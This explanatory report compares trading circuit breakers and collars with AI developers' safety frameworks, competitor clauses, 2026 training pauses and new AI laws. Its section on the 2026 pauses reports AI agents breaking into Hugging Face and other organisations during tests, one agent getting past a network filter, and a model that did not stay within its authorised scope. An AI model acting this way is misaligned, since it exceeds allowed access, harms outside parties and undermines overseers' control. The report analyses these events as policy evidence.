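ESMA then drafted detailed rules that would require most venues to use two kinds of check. A static check compares the price with a reference that stays fixed for some time, such as the result of the last auction, and a dynamic check compares it with something more recent, such as the last trade. Suppose a share starts at €100, with a static limit of 10% and a dynamic limit of 3%. A sudden fall to €96 triggers the dynamic check. If the price instead falls by €1 a minute, each step is too small to trigger the dynamic check, but the static check stops the fall after ten minutes. A venue that wants to use only one kind would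 have to show its regulator that one is enough.

The draft also requires each venue to write down its method for choosing thresholds and review it at least once a year, taking into account how often its halts have triggered. It contains no percentages. ESMA says that venues keep "broad discretion" and that the rules mostly make binding its 2017 guidelines and a 2023 briefing. The draft is a control mandate for exchanges, much like the one the SEC imposed on American brokers. It leaves in place venues' separate duty to have collars that reject erroneous orders.

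ESMA proposed that venues publish information at least once a year on when their halts had triggered, but dropped the idea after consulting the industry. Several respondents said that such figures could mislead the public, damage confidence or help manipulators. One added that venues might set their thresholds to avoid frequent halts. Limits could plausibly loosen this way, since a strict venue would look like a troubled one. ESMA decided that venues should instead give the information privately to their national regulators. Private reporting spares strict venues the embarrassment, but it also makes it harder for investors to notice a venue whose halts hardly ever trigger.

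ESMA sent its draft circuit-breaker rules to the European Commission on 10 April 2025, and the older guidance applies until the new rules take effect. In October 2025 the Commission postponed 115 financial measures until at least October 2027 because they could be costly or complicated for the industry. Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission deprioritises non-essential level 2 acts* (2025) lists only some of these measures, and the circuit-breaker rules are not among those it lists.

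In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that ESMA directly supervise the EU's significant trading venues, including any with at least 5% of EU trading in shares. The EU has more than 300 venues, and the ten largest handle about 75% of trading, according to Arendt's *Market Integration Package*. A single supervisor could compare the big venues' thresholds and question the loose ones, which is hard for national regulators because each sees only a few. The European Parliament and the member states have to approve the plan first, and it would not necessarily create a common threshold.

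### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

European share prices fell suddenly on the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. At 8:56 London time, a trader at Citigroup's London business tried to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million to offset a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

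The trader did check the total. But a data feed was down, and the software used a price of −1, so the box showed −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected to see. FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator, follows the basket through the bank's systems:

| What happened to the orders | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
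| Blocked when the trader entered them | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The first checks produced 711 warnings in a window that displayed only 18 lines at a time. The trader did not scroll down and overrode every warning that the system allowed traders to override. A second window showed the true value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trading system divided the orders into small pieces to sell over the day, so Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest at 9:10.

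The shares were listed in 13 countries. Within five minutes of the first sale, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. Stockholm's main index fell by about 8% at its worst. Prices recovered within minutes. The FCA says only that the fall coincided with the sales, but the sales are the most likely cause. Europe had no rule to stop trading everywhere at once, and Citigroup kept selling until the trader cancelled the orders.

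Since 2013, the software on Citigroup's New York desk had cancelled any basket above a set value, which was $4 billion by 2022. The London desk used the same software without that block. The $4 billion limit was loose, at about 70 times what the trader meant to sell, but it would have stopped the mistaken basket, which was more than a hundred times the limit. Even a loose limit would also have helped Knight if the firm had connected it.

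Citigroup had also loosened a limit. Its trading system suspended sales of a share once the price had moved a certain percentage from its level when the order arrived. Staff sensibly raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made prices more volatile, but nobody reviewed it again until after the accident. The FCA's account contains no sign that rivals' looser limits played any part in this. The FCA found that the 5% setting would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. Citigroup restored the 5% limit four days after the accident, and a week later London had its own $4 billion block.

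In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, after a 30% discount for settling. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of British banks, fined it a further £33.9 million (PRA's *Final Notice* (2024)). Together the fines exceeded the bank's trading loss of $48 million, whereas Knight's penalty was under 3% of its loss. Fines that large give other banks a better reason to look for gaps in their controls in advance. But Citigroup had already been fined £43.9 million in 2019 for weak controls elsewhere in its British business, and its London operation still had no block on oversized baskets.

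### Looking for a race to loosen

Exchanges sometimes change their collar rules. In 2019 NYSE Arca, which trades options as well as shares, proposed to change how it treated options orders that had run into a collar, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2019). Such a change is not in itself evidence of pressure from rivals. In another filing published by the SEC, its sister exchange NYSE American argued that applying collars to incoming orders gave it a chance to attract more orders to trade against. That would be a reason to keep a collar rather than loosen it, although NYSE American was arguing for its own rule.

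Between 2015 and 2026, the filings by NYSE and Nasdaq mostly added collars or extended them to new orders and hours. None shows an exchange loosening a collar because a competitor had a looser one. There are only a handful of these filings, and an exchange that loosened a collar for this reason might not say so. Still, the pattern is the opposite of naked access, where brokers won customers by dropping checks.

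Crypto exchanges are a harder test of self-imposed limits, because many of them operate with little regulation and an exchange that sets a limit can lose business. They let customers trade with borrowed money, up to a cap on leverage. With leverage of 100, a customer who puts up $1,000 holds a $100,000 position, and a 1% fall in the price wipes out the stake. With leverage of 20, it takes a 5% fall. When the stake is nearly gone, the exchange automatically sells the position, which can push the price down further and wipe out the next customer's stake.

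In July 2021 FTX, then one of the largest crypto exchanges, cut its maximum leverage from 101 times to 20, and Binance, the largest, said it had already capped new accounts at 20. Regulators in several countries were pressing Binance at the time, so this was not purely voluntary restraint. Other exchanges went on offering 100 or more. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, exchanges closed about $19 billion of leveraged positions within a day, according to the data company CoinGlass. Customers could still find high leverage four years after the cuts. That fits a market in which restraint by a few exchanges doesn't spread, but it doesn't show that any exchange raised its cap for fear of losing customers to another.

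### Why an exchange might stay strict

A strict collar costs a stock exchange very little. In the earlier example, NYSE's collar blocked the sale of 1,500 shares at $96, which would lose the exchange $4.50 in revenue at a hypothetical fee of 0.30 cents a share. A strict leverage limit costs a crypto exchange more, because customers who use leverage want it all the time, and the exchange earns more in fees when they trade larger positions.

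The trades a collar blocks are also the most likely to cause trouble. NYSE based its 2015 collar percentages on its own guidelines for identifying clearly erroneous trades, so without the collar it might have had to cancel many of the blocked trades afterwards. Cancellations always upset someone, and in August 2015 fear of them kept some market makers from trading at all.

Members may also ask for limits, since a broker is responsible for its customers' mistakes and an exchange's check can catch ones the broker missed. Reputation can also help, as NYSE claimed it did with the slow mode. All these reasons would be much weaker for a limit that got in customers' way every day, but a 3% collar blocks so few legitimate trades that a rival without one has almost nothing extra to offer.

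## AI developers' own safety limits

A strict safety limit can cost an AI developer far more than the few dollars in fees a stock exchange loses from a strict price collar, because the developer may have to hold back a new model while its rivals release theirs. Several developers have still published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that different capabilities require. The first, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of 2023, included a pledge to stop if safeguards fell short. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge and gave competition as a reason. The evidence for a race to loosen limits is mixed, however, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all held back training or releases over the rest of the year.

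### The pledge and its early revisions

A safety framework is mostly a set of if-then promises. If tests show that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, for example, the developer promises to add certain safeguards before releasing it. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Its safeguards included software that screens users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

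Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. From October 2024, however, the policy included an exception under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of the capability thresholds without equivalent measures.

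A computer can check whether a share price is within a set band, but it can't check in the same way how useful an AI model would be to a weapon maker. Staff have to run tests and debate the results, and executives then decide. The company therefore judges for itself whether its own limit requires a delay that would hurt its business.

Anthropic revised the policy three times before 2026. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum time between full evaluations from three months to six, and replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It also tightened the policy in some places by adding new thresholds.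 The reasons it recorded are mostly practical. For example, it said that testing every three months forced teams to test often instead of well.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to publish a case that the model would not act on goals of its own. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy containing the threshold with version 3.0. The model is unlikely to have caused the rewrite, which probably took longer than two weeks, but the old rules were clearly about to become demanding.

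Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests of dangerous capabilities had produced ambiguous results, which made a weak case for asking others to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to meet the strictest safeguards alone, because stopping the most capable state hackers would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

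Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic claims that restraint by one developer could leave everyone less safe, whereas in the two-firm game a strict firm loses profit but its restraint still protects other people. Whether restraint backfires in this way depends on how rivals respond. Suppose each of two developers has a 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 4%. If one pauses and poses no risk, the total falls to 2%. The pause increases the total risk only if the other developer's risk roughly doubles, perhaps because it gains customers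 and researchers and no longer has a careful rival to copy. A pause of a few weeks is very unlikely to do that, though a pause of several years might. The argument is therefore a better reason to drop an open-ended pledge than to avoid ever pausing alone.

### Plans for one company and for all

Version 3.0 separated the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks every developer should take. The table summarises both lists as of version 3.4.

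| When AI can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that users and thieves won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Extend those protections to more uses, and warn policymakers of specific threats | Make the same argument for well-funded groups |
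| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that such sabotage won't happen |
| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Start ambitious security projects, log critical development work, test models' behaviour and publish findings | Make a strong argument covering state-backed attackers, company insiders and the models themselves |

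The gap between the two lists depends on the danger. Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard on its own for known weapons and for sabotage, but for automated research it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry. The gap is therefore widest for the most powerful systems, where a company would also lose the most by delaying.

Anthropic also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it calls "not hard commitments". It has met some of these goals. One was to become, by January 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its own weapons safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October 2026. Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had met it, but the policy requires outside review of risk reports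 in some circumstances.

### The three competitor clauses

An appendix to the policy contains three competitor clauses, which make Anthropic's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
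| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

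None of these clauses requires a delay when the race is close and one rival is careless. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each about to build a highly capable model, Anthropic is not in the lead, and one rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic might have to copy a cheap safeguard from the careful rival, but it could keep training. The pressure to loosen limits is greatest in this case. But Anthropic stresses that it remains free to pause and would "strongly consider" doing so in cases that the clauses don't cover.

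A promise to match careful competitors can give them a reason to be careful. In the earlier game, suppose firm A commits to copying firm B. Both then earn 8 if B is strict and 5 if B is loose. B can no longer earn 10 by loosening alone, so it does better to be strict, even without a fine.

But B must believe the promise, and A must be able to see B's limits quickly. With several competitors, the promise also lapses as soon as one is careless. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

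### Deciding when the clauses apply

Anthropic treats its research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The second condition is met if capabilities improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, plausibly because of automation, and seem likely to speed up further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together have the effect of a ninefold increase in computing power. A year at double the pace would bring two normal years of progress, equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

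Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, narrowed this definition. Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed if AI is speeding up its research but other factors keep overall progress steady or slowing. It reasoned that such a trend need not lead to ever-faster improvement. Version 3.4 was the fifth of the year and the ninth since 2023.

In its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had access to the private version, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, although most of the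 relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's separate estimate of how much progress had sped up ranged from about 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide to show whether the company is above or below a threshold of 2.

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. Its prospectus had already warned that the company might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Zinner points out that the forecasts behind the decision are mostly not public. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications", and version 3.4 remained the current policy on 12 November.

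Anthropic's promises to delay apply only if the threshold is met and the company has either clear evidence that it is well ahead or strong evidence that all its close competitors are careful. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has written that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a clear lead hard to show.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other developers have made their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

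If every developer kept that last condition, there could be no race to the bottom, because each could loosen its limits only in response to a looser rival and would have to stay stricter than that rival. A single developer without the condition could lead the others to loosen theirs, though never quite to its own level. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked another company, so it may change or remove the condition.

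The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* argued that some safeguards are worth much less to society unless all developers adopt them, and that the company's own adoption might therefore depend on whether others did the same. It did not list steps the company would take before relaxing its safeguards.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) set a limit that could loosen when competitors released dangerous models. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival had already released a model that made the same attack possible, Meta's model would no longer be unique in enabling it, and Meta could arguably release it without changing its rules.

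All three companies published these provisions in the first half of 2025, when Anthropic's policy already had its exception for careless rivals. Anthropic loosened its policy further in February 2026, which would fit a race to loosen limits, but it never said it was responding to these provisions. The same companies had earlier become stricter together, since Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months of the first RSP.

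### Was it a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the rewrite of its responsible scaling policy on the day it came out. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, he expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast", or committing in advance to limits it could not later drop. But he argued that the policy had never really bound Anthropic in this way. The company could always revise it, and earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have got a different impression.

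If he is right, Anthropic did not break the letter of its policy, but the policy was a weaker limit than many people had thought. The only penalty for changing it was embarrassment, which seems to have done Anthropic little harm. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement about the risks it was taking. Anthropic still raised over $81 billion in the sale, the most any company ever had.

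The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, viewed the change more favourably. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it judged that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI valued the new roadmap and risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. Its main worry was that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their commitments, starting the kind of race to loosen limits that Anthropic had tried to prevent.

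By the autumn, critics had a longer list of complaints. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, which includes the loss of the unilateral pledge to slow down or stop. Amodei responded by citing sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepted that these were substantial but thought outside considerations had forced several of them.

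Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic does less in practice than it promises. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that the company's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees has "not entirely survived contact with reality", partly because it wants to protect its trade secrets. He also objects that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California's AI law, which he takes as a sign that companies could satisfy a mandatory risk report only on paper if they wanted to. The separate document is weaker evidence than the evaluators' access, because a company can have a good reason to keep legal duties apart from voluntary ones. Both complaints concern whether outsiders can hold the company to its word, and Karnofsky does not answer that in his defence.

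### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, three AI developers stopped work that their rivals were continuing, which shows that competitors do not always loosen their limits when they can.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability that was supposed to be isolated. In response, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent in another training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped tool use by its most capable models much more widely, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

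Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments.

| Company | What it paused | For how long | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face |
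| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same attack |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer | Its models breached three organisations |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and operation of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in new safeguards | An agent got past a network filter |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Amodei |

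Companies also held back finished models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. That month, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He said this while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, and Amodei thought the company had probably lost a large part of its lead of several months as a result.

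### Incidents, law or self-restraint

Incidents explain most of the pauses in training. A company whose agents have just attacked someone else's computers faces lawsuits, investigations and a loss of customers, so it has its own reasons to stop, as does a firm in the two-firm game if it bears the losses from its accidents. But these developers were reacting to losses they had already suffered, as Knight Capital was when it fixed one trading desk after its 2011 mistake and left the others alone.

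The companies presented the pauses as their own decisions, but the prospect of regulation may have influenced them. Axios reported a Senate investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September, and a company that expects new rules has a reason to look responsible before legislators write them.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain if AI developers are racing each other, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 only six days before the news broke. But OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to shelve it, since a model that goes beyond what its users authorise is a poor product and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

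Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, is the best candidate for an example of self-restraint. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" given how close the developers are. He also wrote that no incident or credible concern about one had caused it. Anthropic wanted time to protect the finished model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

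No competitor clause appears to have forced Anthropic to delay the model. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in a filing on 26 October, two weeks before it told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. It delayed the model because its safeguards were not yet good enough, even though it had already dropped its promise to stop without adequate safeguards.

Sceptics doubt how much Anthropic gave up with the delay. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can tell when training starts. Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research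 continued during the delay, which would make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

The post's author still believed that a delay had taken place, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Securities law therefore gives outsiders some reason to trust what a listed company says about its own limits, but it does not make those limits strict.

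Competition can also reward caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Customers might similarly pay a strict firm a premium, but here the reward comes from staff. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters. Either way, this pressure works best for practices that recruits can see and that cost little to copy, so it is less suited to holding back a model, which is expensive.

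The pauses with a known length lasted between two weeks and a few months. A developer can recover from a pause that short. OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped parts of their training at about the same time in the summer, which reduced the disadvantage to each. A standing promise to stop for as long as safety requires has no time limit. That may be why developers could pause in 2026 but declined to promise that they always would.

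Anthropic has also set itself a new rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. It may use the model for safety work during that time. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, which is at least four times as long. He calls the 14-day rule an experiment, so the two periods may not be strictly comparable.

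## Laws and a voluntary accord covering AI developers

Anthropic wrote its 14-day rule itself and can drop it at any time. A law can take that choice away. By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois all had laws aimed at the largest AI developers, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Most of these call for each developer to write and follow its own plan, much as the SEC's market access rule lets each broker choose its own thresholds. None sets one level of safety for all developers, whereas the price bands set one percentage for every exchange.

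| | Who is covered | What it fixes | Who checks | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ training calculations | A common duty to reduce severe risks, but no set level | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations, with the main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Each developer's own plan | State officials | $1 million per violation |
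| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Each developer's own plan | A new state office and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Illinois SB 315 | Main duties above $500 million in revenue | Each developer's own plan, with a yearly audit | Outside auditors and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| California SB 813 | Auditors of AI systems | Who counts as a qualified auditor | A state agency | None for developers |
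| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Each company's own controls, with outside assessment | Company boards and outside auditors | None |

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect a year later.

### The European duties

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", test the model with methods "reflecting the state of the art", report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

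Of the rules in the table, this is the closest to a common limit, because every developer above the threshold has the same duties. But the Act does not define how much risk is too much. The state of the art also depends partly on what the leading developers do, so the duty gets stricter if they all become more careful and might get looser if they all relax.

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that developers can follow to show that they comply. A developer that signs it promises to write a safety framework, define which risks it will accept, and go ahead with a model only if the risks meet those criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show that it does in some other way.

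Under the code, then, the developer sets its own limits. The Commission can question them. It sees the plan without redactions, may test models itself, and can require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. These powers make the European system stricter than a simple duty to have a plan. The Commission could not fine the developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so there has been little time for a case.

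### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer with more than $500 million in revenue the year before to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that a single incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

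The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects its models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The developer decides the content of these descriptions. The SEC's rule required a broker's controls to be reasonably designed and its thresholds to be appropriate. SB 53 has no similar test of a plan's quality, so a developer could set very high thresholds and still comply.

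Each of the law's disclosure rules is the same for every developer it covers. Developers must publish a report on each new model no later than its release, and the largest developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. The largest must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

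New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law partly because the governor approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. They also replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue threshold. New York thus weakened its penalties to bring them closer to California's before its law took effect. It kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is shorter than California's. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules. New York could therefore tighten some requirements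 later without passing another law.

Illinois copied most of this and added an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. According to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

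According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the audit covers compliance with the law's framework requirements. An auditor might find that a developer skipped a promised test or left a required topic out of its plan, but probably has no power to demand a harder test than the developer promised.

### Changing the plan instead of following it

Suppose two large developers in California, A and B, are about to release rival models. In its frontier AI framework, A commits to having outside experts test each model for 30 days, while B commits to "appropriate testing". If both skip the outside tests, A has broken the law but B probably hasn't, because SB 53 penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

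A could also have changed its plan first. The law allows this as long as the developer publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. It doesn't require the new plan to be as strict as the old one, or anyone to approve it.

If a month's delay would cost A $50 million in sales, a $1 million penalty would do little to deter it, and changing the plan costs even less. A court might count several violations, but it would take 50 at the maximum penalty to match the cost of waiting. In the two-firm game, the expected penalty is far below what A gains by loosening. Illinois's audits would make it more likely that someone catches A, but even if they raised the chance from one in ten to certainty, the expected penalty for one violation would rise from $100,000 to $1 million, which is still too low. The European maximum is much higher. A developer with €20 billion in revenue could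 face a fine of €600 million.

A legal duty to follow one's own plan can discourage strict promises. The more specific Firm A's plan is, the more ways the firm can break it, so its lawyers have a reason to make it as vague as Firm B's. Before the law took effect, vague and precise promises carried much the same legal risk.

Publication works in the other direction, because staff, customers and journalists can compare the two plans, and A has to defend a weaker version in public. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer follows its plan, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also protects staff who work on these risks if they report violations. These measures make it harder for a developer to loosen its limits in secret, but they don't help much if it is willing to do so openly.

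Within two months of SB 53 taking effect, Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to stop, and nothing in the law prevented this. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document for the California law, so the state may not be able to enforce some promises in the company's better-known policy.

### Certified auditors that nobody has to hire

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, deals with the auditors. A state agency will set criteria for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A developer may pay such an organization at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

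The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not "require any person, partnership, or corporation" to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. But if someone sues a developer for harm its AI caused, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". How much weight a court would give the audit is unclear, though a developer that expects lawsuits might think one worth buying.

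Under an earlier version of the law, a state commission would have written both minimum standards and more advanced ones, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The final law leaves out the commission. A developer could have bought an audit against the advanced standards to show customers that it was stricter than its rivals, which is hard to do now. The new criteria might still help developers show this if they lead to comparable audits, but that depends on details the agency has yet to settle.

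Nine days after signing the law, Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria by 1 May 2027, about eight months before the law's deadline. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, he also asked for advice by November on placing verifiers inside AI companies and on a government-verified "kill switch".

### The White House accord

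On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of it. Each company agreed to "implement robust internal controls", have an internal team check that they work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. The controls are meant to cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems without anyone intending it.

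*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord has no penalty, so in the two-firm game it does not change what a firm gains by loosening its limits. A company that broke its word would risk embarrassment and possibly new legislation, since according to the text "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

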